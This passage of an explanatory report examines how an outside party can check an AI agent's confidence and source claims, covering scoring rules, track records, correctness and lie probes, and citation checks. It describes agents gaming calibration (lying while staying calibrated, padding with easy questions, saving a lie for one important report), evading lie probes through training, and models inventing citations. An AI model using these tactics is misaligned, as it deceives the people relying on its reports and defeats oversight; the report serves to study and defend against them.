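| 99% for 50 reports (45 real), 90% for the other 50 (15 real) | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The agent that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company decide which report to read first. It attaches the same figure to real and imaginary flaws, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) proves a similar point about a model that receives different amounts of evidence on the same problem. If the model's confidence doesn't depend on the evidence, part of its error remains even when its calibration is perfect.

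The agent that states 99% and 90% is badly miscalibrated, but its figures still separate the more reliable reports from the less reliable ones. Once the company has the record, it can read "99%" as 90% and "90%" as 30%, as long as the agent's accuracy at each stated figure stays the same.

### Why the Brier score rewards the truth

Suppose an agent believes that a claim is true with probability *q* and states the probability *p*. Its expected Brier loss is

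q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the agent states, and it is zero when *p* = *q*, so the agent does best by stating exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the penalty for being uncertain. It is largest when *q* is 50%, and the agent can lower it only by learning more.

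Without the squaring, the loss would be the plain distance between the stated figure and the outcome, and its expected value would be *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). This falls as *p* rises whenever *q* is above one half, so an agent that was 60% sure would do best by claiming certainty.

A proper rule encourages honesty, but it does not make beliefs accurate.

### Setting a penalty when confidence pays

In the example, the agent's operator may gain from a high figure, perhaps because the company reads confident reports first. Let that gain be *B* times *p*, so that *B* is the difference in value between stating 0% and stating 100%. The company responds by charging *k* times the Brier loss once it knows whether the flaw is real. The operator's expected net gain is

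B·p − k[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

This is highest when B = 2k(p − q), which gives

p = q + B/(2k)

up to the limit of 100%. If *B* is $400 and *k* is $1,000, the agent does best by adding 20 points, and a belief of 70% becomes "90% sure". To keep the exaggeration within 5 points, the company must set *k* to at least ten times *B*, or $4,000. If it checks only one report in five, the expected penalty is a fifth as large, so it must raise *k* to $20,000.

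Honest agents also pay these penalties. With *k* at $4,000 and every report checked, an agent that truthfully states 70% confidence loses $840 per report on average. Unless the company's fee covers this loss, operators will stop sending uncertain reports, including some the company would have wanted to see.

The exaggeration is the same at every level of belief, so a company that knows both *B* and *k* can subtract it, except near the top of the scale. With 20 points of exaggeration, every agent whose belief is 80% or more states 100%, so the company cannot distinguish an 80% belief from a 99% one. The cheap-talk model has the same weakness. The company will also rarely know *B*, which includes any gains the operator makes elsewhere.

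Reducing *B* may be cheaper than raising *k*. The company could do this by paying the same amount for every confirmed flaw, whatever confidence the agent stated. Either way, the money has to matter to someone who can change the agent's behavior. A language model has no money of its own, but its operator can choose another model or rewrite its instructions.

### How many answers a skeptic needs

Suppose the company wants to know how often this agent is right when it says 90%. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, says that the observed accuracy over *n* independent answers will be off by ε or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For an error of 5 points and a probability of 5%, this gives

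n = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

About 740 resolved answers are enough to estimate the agent's accuracy to within 5 points, whatever the true accuracy is. If the true accuracy is close to 90%, about 140 are enough under the normal approximation. Reducing the error from 5 points to 1 requires 25 times as many answers. Each level of confidence needs its own sample, because the agent's accuracy when it states 60% confidence is little evidence of its accuracy when it states 90%.

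Gross overconfidence shows up much sooner. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a September 2026 audit in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%. It got 83% of them right, making 21 errors when its stated confidence implied about two. If the company were comparing only these two accuracy rates, each error would be about 11 times as likely under the lower one. About 26 answers would, on average, shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 1,000.

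Sánchez asked 41 questions three times each, so the 123 answers were not independent. Even if the three answers to each question had always agreed, there would still be 41 independent answers with 7 errors. A model with a true accuracy of 98.5% would do that badly less than once in 100,000 such tests.

Confirming a high figure takes more evidence than refuting it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is right at least 98.5% of the time, the company would need about 200 answers in a row without an error.

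### What the audit found

Sánchez built a data room of invented financial documents and gave six models software tools to search it. For each question, a model had to submit an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had relied on. In the "clean" condition, the room held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the "buried" condition it also held many irrelevant ones.

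In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence between 90 and 100, which hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. It gave 97 answers in that range, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and about 95% of them were right. Its lower figures were less reliable, with only 13 of 20 answers right at an average confidence of 86%. In the buried condition, 17 of 26 such answers were right at an average of 85%. These samples are small, but they suggest that a counterparty should read "86%" from this model on this task as roughly a two-in-three chance of being right.

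A test of confidence depends on grading the answers correctly. Sánchez later reviewed the grading program and found two defective questions. The program had also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Such mistakes make a model look overconfident. Even if all six of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the defective questions were counted as errors, 15 other errors would remain, though the program may have misgraded some of those too. In the buried condition, the models had stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Many confident errors remained under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

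The audit's remedy is a "receipt", a pointer from a single statement to a passage that a third party can open and check. A citation is not a receipt unless someone has verified that the passage supports the statement. While helping to prepare the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three invented claims about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why a single confidence figure for a long message can be misleading.

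A second opinion from another company's model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the six models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation was 0.43 with the original grader and 0.21 after the provisional regrading.

### Other recent results

Other tests confirm that calibration varies widely between models and does not simply follow from accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. It kept the questions private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day.

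Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. A wrong answer given with certainty adds a penalty of 1, 16 times the penalty for a wrong answer at 25%, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still score badly. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its confidence figures carried information about individual answers.

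It also matters whether a model states its confidence before or after it answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer a question correctly, let them answer it, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The later figure was usually better. On mathematics, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.79, but on logic puzzles its ECE worsened from 0.34 to 0.47. The software company should therefore ask whether the agent settled on 90% before or after it tried to trigger the flaw, but it can't assume that a later figure is better.

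A tester can establish beyond dispute whether a formal proof is correct. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) removed consecutive steps from each of 200 proofs and asked 24 models to fill the gap and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to probabilities from 5% to 95%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, while every other model was above 0.2. Opus 4.5 filled 41% of the gaps correctly, yet it was much better calibrated than Gemini 3, which filled 62% and had an ECE of 0.27. Some of the error may come from the conversion, since the models did not choose those probabilities.

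Arkoudas and Batzoglou also calculate what overconfidence would cost someone who trusted it. If a model's stated confidence of 95% were accurate, risking $19 to win $1 on its answer would be a fair bet. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the bet loses $5 on average.

The newest models' stated confidence is still useful in some tests and misleading in others. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 points when it judged whether texts contained fabricated content. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use decades of raw satellite data to answer questions about changes in land use. The four most accurate agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.84, so their confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers to check first.

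A low stated confidence can also carry a lot of information. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of an anonymous text. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. A counterparty that ignored every answer with a stated confidence below 50% could have discarded correct ones.

### How a good record can mislead

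Calibration is measured over a set of answers, but the company has to decide whether to rely on a single answer. Suppose an agent answers 50 easy questions, all correctly, and 50 hard ones, 80% correctly. If it said "90%" every time, its calibration looks perfect. But it made ten errors on the hard questions, when its stated confidence implied five. Its Brier score is 0.09, only slightly worse than the 0.08 of an agent that correctly stated 100% for the easy questions and 80% for the hard ones.

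*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 11 real models, now outdated, which were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Mortality tables gave the true probability for each guess, so each stated probability could be checked separately, which is rarely possible. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. Good averages can also hide smaller differences. The decision model in *GLiDE* (2026) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% overall but 7.5% on questions of knowledge.

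An agent can also exploit the fact that calibration is averaged over many reports. If it is certain that nine reports are true and knows that the tenth is false, it can state 90% confidence in all ten and remain perfectly calibrated. It can therefore lie regularly without losing calibration, as long as it understates its confidence in enough true claims to offset the lies.

A speaker that chooses the questions can also lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by adding easy ones. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 100 hard questions and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0.30. If it adds 900 trivial questions, states 99% confidence on them and gets 99% right, its ECE falls to 0.03, although it is no better at the hard ones. An operator can also choose which agent's record to present. If 1,000 agents each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right, and the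 operator can show the company only that one.

A speaker that picks its own questions in good faith may still overestimate how many it can answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, some because they had already been solved, which left 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. Selection probably contributed to this, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates as solvable will keep many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems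 it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

A record may also stop applying when the subject changes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* compared models specialized in such judgments and found that the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for only 15%. Kale found that confidence behaved much the same after translation from English into Marathi, but became much less reliable on questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking region. Confidence can also stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify the age of a text's author. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Fable 5, close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was on average more confident when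 it was wrong. A model's record on flaws in web applications may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on flaws in a database, even if the company can establish that the same model is answering.

Finally, an agent can tell the truth until the case that matters, then lie. After 1,000 true reports, one false report lowers its accuracy only to 99.9%, and the company cannot predict the false report from the record. The operator has a reason to protect a good record only if the future business it brings is worth more than what the operator would gain by lying.

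### What the counterparty can do

The company can ask for calibration within groups, such as hard cases, reports about one programming language or reports that would trigger an expensive response. It should define the groups itself, because the agent's operator could choose them so that errors cancel out within each group. This takes more data: at about 140 answers per group, 20 groups need 2,800 resolved reports. Even in the narrowest group, calibration is an average over many reports, so it can't show whether the stated confidence is right for the report at hand.

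If the company chooses the questions, the agent cannot pad the test with easy ones. The company could give the agent programs with flaws that only its own engineers know about, mixed with programs they have checked thoroughly. It could then score the agent's answers immediately. The test programs must look like ordinary work so that the agent cannot recognize them.

If there are too many reports to check them all, the company can use the agent's stated confidence to organize a sample, even if it doesn't trust that confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident by at least 10 points on a benchmark of questions with images, so it used their stated confidence only to sort answers into groups, and auditors checked a random sample from each. The better the agent's discrimination, the fewer reports the company needs to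 check. With the agent above that states 90% and 30%, the company could estimate overall accuracy as precisely as with a simple random sample while checking about 38% fewer reports. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the company has to check as many reports as with a simple random sample, but the estimate is still valid.

None of these methods deals with a lie saved for one important report. To guard against that, the company can ask the operator to bet on the report. Suppose the company pays a fee *F* if the flaw is real and keeps the operator's deposit *D* if it is not. An operator who assigns probability *q* to the flaw being real expects to gain only if qF > (1 − q)D, or q > D/(F + D). With a fee of $1,000 and a deposit of $9,000, the operator must be more than 90% sure. Accepting the bet is therefore evidence about this particular report, and even an operator with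 no track record can provide it.

The bet shows what the operator believes, but that belief may be wrong. It doesn't reliably show even the belief if the operator can earn more than $9,000 elsewhere from being believed, for instance by distracting the company's engineers during an attack. Someone also has to rule on whether the flaw is real and serious. The company would keep the deposit by ruling that it isn't, so a careful operator will insist on a judge that neither side controls.

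## Checking self-reports against a model's activations

Someone who can record an agent's activations while it produces an answer can use them to estimate how likely that answer is to be right, whatever confidence the agent states. The usual tool is a correctness probe, which turns the activations into a probability that the answer is right. Track records and bets don't use this internal information.

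### Building a correctness probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built probes for two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their procedure is typical:

1. They had the model answer 10,000 trivia questions, reasoning in writing before each answer.
2. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution. The researchers checked 700 of its marks by hand.
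3. They recorded the model's activations at one layer just before it gave its answer, which produced a list of several thousand numbers.
4. They fitted a linear classifier. It gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum is high before right answers and low before wrong ones.
5. They tested the probe on 1,000 questions from each of four question sets, three of which had contributed nothing to its training.

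The classifier converts the weighted sum into a probability:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The score is 50% when w·h + b is 0 and about 90% when it is 2.2. The probe does not change the model, and the score takes almost no computation once someone has recorded the activations.

### What the score means

Xi and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-14B had to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York, but the right answer is Glasgow. The model stated a confidence of 85%, while the probe's score was 66%.

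If the probe is calibrated, that score means that about 66% of answers with similar activations are right, as long as the new questions resemble those in its training. The probe contains no facts about British cities that could rule out York. It also learns the mistakes of whoever marked the training answers. If engineers had marked harmless bugs as serious flaws, a probe for flaw reports would learn to do the same.

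The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could tell whether an answer was correct from activations at places in the text where altering the activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

### Probe scores and stated confidence compared

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model with 8 billion weights that forecasts events from news articles. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 came true 44% of the time. A probe on the model's activations was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

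The table also includes two open-weight GLM models that Sarfati and colleagues tested on forecasts, and Qwen3-14B on two of the question sets that Xi and colleagues kept out of the probe's training. AUROC is again the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
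| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, questions about people and places | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, search-engine questions | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

For the first model, the probe separates right from wrong forecasts no better than the stated probability does. A counterparty with a long enough record could get much the same benefit by reading "93%" as 70%. For the other models, the probe also discriminates better, so it contains information that the stated figure lacks. (For GLM-4.7-Flash, this gain is no longer statistically clear once the researchers remove cases in which the reasoning had already given away the answer.)

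A correction based on a record may also fail on new subjects. When Xi and colleagues corrected Qwen's stated figures using its results on trivia, the ECE was 0.013 on further trivia questions but averaged 0.274 across the other three sets. The probe, also fitted to trivia, had an average ECE of about 0.06 on those three sets.

Probes have less of an advantage over stated confidence in mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two on five open models. The probes nearly halved the calibration error on factual and logical questions, but in mathematics they reduced it by only 0.06 after the model had answered. Sarfati and colleagues tested a model trained to state calibrated confidence in mathematics. After a standard correction, its stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

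### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

If activations contain a better estimate than the one the model states, the stated figure must come at least partly from something else. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

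Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the result suggests that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence largely separately. The stated figure still carries some information, as the AUROC values in the table show. The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The similarity between these differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. All their models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

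Kumaran and colleagues investigated what causes the confidence ratings that Gemma 3 27B states. They found that the model forms a representation of its confidence immediately after it writes an answer and retrieves it later, when it must state a rating. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at that point in a high-confidence case with those from a low-confidence case. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had no such effect. The activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10%.

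This is better evidence than the detection of injected concepts that "I am 90% sure" can be a grounded report, because the activations came from the model's ordinary work. But the state being reported may not be a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would later decline, even though it separated right from wrong answers less well than the model's output probabilities did. An agent that writes "90%" may be accurately reporting how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the company takes the figure as the chance that the flaw is real.

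### Training a model to state the probe's figure

A probe needs activations, which most counterparties never see. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe only during training. They had the model answer questions, replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, and discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the remaining responses. On the three question sets not used in training, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its accuracy rose slightly. A version trained without this replacement still had an ECE of 0.522.

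Xi and colleagues also tried training the model to state how often it had actually answered each question correctly. These targets were closer to its true accuracy than the probe's scores were, but the model trained on them was less well calibrated on new subjects (ECE 0.227). They suggest that it is easier for a model to learn to report what its activations already encode than to report facts about its accuracy that they don't encode.

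A model trained this way is easier for the software company to use than a probe, because the better figure appears in the message. The company still needs evidence that the operator is using that model and has not told it to sound more confident.

### Comparing how a model chooses with how it reports

A correctness probe can show that a stated figure is wrong, but not whether the report and the behavior it describes have the same cause. To test for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues gave each of 100 fictional characters hidden preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might give one weight to a washing machine's noise and another to its price. Qwen3-32B learned to choose between products on behalf of each character, but during training it was never told the weights or asked to describe them.

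The researchers used the model's choices to infer the weights it was applying. In separate conversations, they asked it to state those weights as numbers. They called its reports faithful if the stated weights matched the inferred ones. The model learned to choose according to the intended weights before its reports became accurate. After 1,000 training steps, its inferred weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the stated ones. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

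To compare models that chose alike but reported differently, the researchers froze the early and late versions and trained a small adapter on each for a new character, using the same data. They kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well, but the model built on the early version reported unfaithfully (a correlation below 0.3) and the one built on the late version reported faithfully (above 0.9).

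They then measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices, and separately to its reports, by gradually switching the adapter on and attributing the change in output to its parts. An adapter's attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between these two lists of contributions. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, the contributions to both choosing and reporting peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to choosing peaked 11 layers later.

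As a causal check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The test compares where the two computations take place, so the tester doesn't have to understand the report, and the model could even write it in a private code. In principle, the method can therefore be used on reports that nobody can check against outside facts.

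The evidence so far comes from a very narrow setting, in which the preferences were simple weighted sums and the researchers tested adapters, not whole models. All the faithful models were built on the late version and all the unfaithful ones on the early version, so other effects of longer training may explain some of the difference. The scores also overlap. If they followed normal distributions with the published averages and spreads, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues say that the method distinguishes groups, not individual models, and that low similarity is weak evidence against a report. A company therefore can't yet use this test to determine whether one agent's message is grounded.

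### Probes for lying

Researchers build lie probes to detect a mismatch between a model's statements and what it represents as true. If an agent misreads a function and reports a nonexistent flaw in good faith, a good correctness probe should give the report a low score, but a good lie probe should not flag it. A working lie probe would be especially valuable for the claim "I have told nobody else", because the agent may know whether it is true and the company has no trace to inspect.

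Researchers need examples of lies to train such a probe, and they often get them by telling a model to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that the probe may then learn to recognize the instruction rather than the lie. In one of its checks, the inserted responses stated no value, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the instruction to be honest from the instruction to deceive.

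von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models, some of them playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if it fitted the character. Many probes failed to flag these falsehoods. One may object that role-play isn't lying, but the researchers also built three tests that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it. The other two tests made false answers more likely than true ones, or had the model play a character who privately held a false belief. Every earlier probe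 failed at least one test. A new probe by the same team passed all three.

Lie probes also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In a 2025 study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues asked a model whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No" and read the activations at that point. They reported near-perfect detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this method on four other kinds of lie and reported an average AUROC of 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A standard linear probe averaged 0.47. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, the linear probe's AUROC was below 0.15, so it usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. On the lies closest to "I have told nobody else", in which models denied knowing a secret, the probe scored 0.40 at one layer and 0.56 at another.

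The activations did contain usable information. When Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on examples of each kind of lie, the probes averaged 0.93, again using the activations after the follow-up question. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tested probes on ten datasets, also recommends building them for particular kinds of deception. But a counterparty rarely knows in advance which kind to expect.

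A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of agents based on Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations for signs that the agents had falsified something. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also accumulate over a long exchange. At the 2% setting, if false alarms are independent, 20 neutral turns will produce at least one about a third of the time.

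Sarfati and colleagues also call their correctness probe a lie detector, but in a different sense. They removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning did not change. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. These shifts reveal an influence that the model did not mention, but the model may not have represented the omission as false. The tester also has to run the model again without the article.

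### What a correctness probe can miss

A probe can achieve a high AUROC just by detecting which questions are hard. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a small model after the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic problems, before it had stated an answer, and predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of problems, simple features of the question and the probabilities of the model's tokens predicted success about as well as the probe did. To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so it had detected more than difficulty, though there were only 73 pairs. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that an outsider could have found much of this information in the text.

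Xi and colleagues made the same comparison among answers to a single question and obtained an AUROC of about 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than choosing the most common answer. If a probe for flaw reports worked mainly by detecting difficult code, the company could learn little from its score about whether the agent had read this file correctly.

Consistently wrong answers are even harder to catch. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the choices, the average probe score was still 0.67. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when a user asked again without supplying new evidence. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had suggested. In that model, the score seemed to follow how firmly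 the model held an answer, whether or not the answer was true. The pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models. Still, no probe can extract a fact that the model lacks, so an agent that has thoroughly misread a function may get a high score when it reports a flaw that doesn't exist.

A probe may also become unreliable on a new subject. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained on trivia still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its percentages were no longer calibrated. The forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on questions drawn from a different news source. None of these experiments involved software flaws. To build a probe for the agent in the example, its maker would need a large set of the agent's reports, with a reliable verdict on each, and would have to refit the probe for every new model.

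### Training against the probe

Rewarding a model for high probe scores may change its activations without improving its answers. The probe reads one weighted sum of the activations, and training can raise that sum while the rest of the network computes the same answer. Kirin changed activations directly, pushing them along directions taken from probes, and the model's answers did not improve. Lie probes have the same problem, since a model trained to avoid triggering them might become more honest or might only learn to represent its lies differently.

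Training a model to state the probe's figure is less direct, because the reward applies to the text, not the activations. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether even this would improve or degrade the signal the probe measures. A developer should therefore retest the probe on newly labeled answers after every round of training.

Someone who controls the model while it runs can change its stated confidence without training it. Miao and Ungar changed the average confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated on mathematics problems from 45% to 18% or 86% by adding or subtracting one pattern of activations. An operator could use the same method to make an agent sound sure.

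### Who builds and runs the probe

Suppose the agent adds to its message that a correctness probe gives this report a score of 92%. The software company cannot compute the score itself and doesn't know whether the probe exists, which model it reads, or how well it did in tests. The operator may also have generated several versions of the report and sent only the one with the highest score.

The company can compare the score with outcomes, as it does with the agent's stated confidence. Once it has a record of outcomes, the score is useful only if it separates real flaws from imaginary ones better than the agent's stated confidence does. Before then, a score from a probe with published test results is a better starting point than "90% sure", provided that the operator has little to gain by inventing the score.

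An auditor with access to the weights could make the score much more credible by building the probe, testing it on flaws the operator has not seen, fixing the number of attempts in advance and keeping the probe secret so that nobody can train against it. The company would then have to trust the auditor instead of the operator. A cryptographic proof that a given computation was run could reduce the need for this trust somewhat by tying the score to a particular model and probe, but it could not show that the probe measures correctness.

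The company can also run a probe without anyone's cooperation by feeding the agent's messages to an open-weight model and reading that model's activations, as *AgentDecept* did with the Gemini transcripts. These activations come from the model that reads the messages, not from the agent that wrote them. If the agent's messages are identical whether its claim to have told nobody else is true or false, the open-weight model's activations will be the same in both cases.

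## Claims about where an answer came from

A probe score concerns whether a report is right. The agent also says where its report came from: "I found it by reading this file." The software company has reason to check this claim, because if the agent picked up the flaw from a public forum, attackers may have read the same post.

A citation can imply three separate claims. Support means the document backs the statement. Use means the system relied on the document when it produced the statement. Origin means the system learned the statement from the document during training. Each claim needs its own test, and a citation can pass one and fail another.

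| Claim | Test | A case that passes this test but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Read the document | A page says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but the model would have answered "Berlin" without it (no use) |
| Use | Remove the document and run the model again | A model summarizes an article published this morning, long after its training ended (no origin) |
| Origin | Search or test the training data | A model garbles a date from a history book it trained on, and the book gives a different date (no support) |

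The Berlin case comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations measure only correctness.

### Whether the document supports the answer

The company can check whether a cited document supports the answer by opening the document and reading it. The result does not depend on how the agent behaved, so a citation the reader can open works as a certificate for this one claim. Recent evaluations suggest that readers should not skip the check.

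Some of the links that AI systems cite are dead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, none newer than 2025. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were invented. The rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long cited reports, and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Some of these pages may have existed without the archive saving them. Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

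A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the statement. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek using conversations donated by users and controlled tests. They split each response into single claims and had a language model judge whether a page's text implied each one. In a sample, its verdicts agreed with human ones 93% of the time. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the system had retrieved but did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page it had found. Invented links were rarer, at 1% to 2%.

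Amani and colleagues describe claims supported by uncited pages as relying on those pages. Their test shows only that the pages support the claims, since the model may have known the same facts from training.

In research systems built from several agents, a statement can lose its source each time one agent passes its work to the next. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's sentences with that agent's own input in three leading open-source systems. They counted four kinds of error:

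- the input does not support the sentence;
- the sentence relies on input that had no citation;
- the sentence has no citation, although its input had one;
- the sentence cites only some of the sources it needs.

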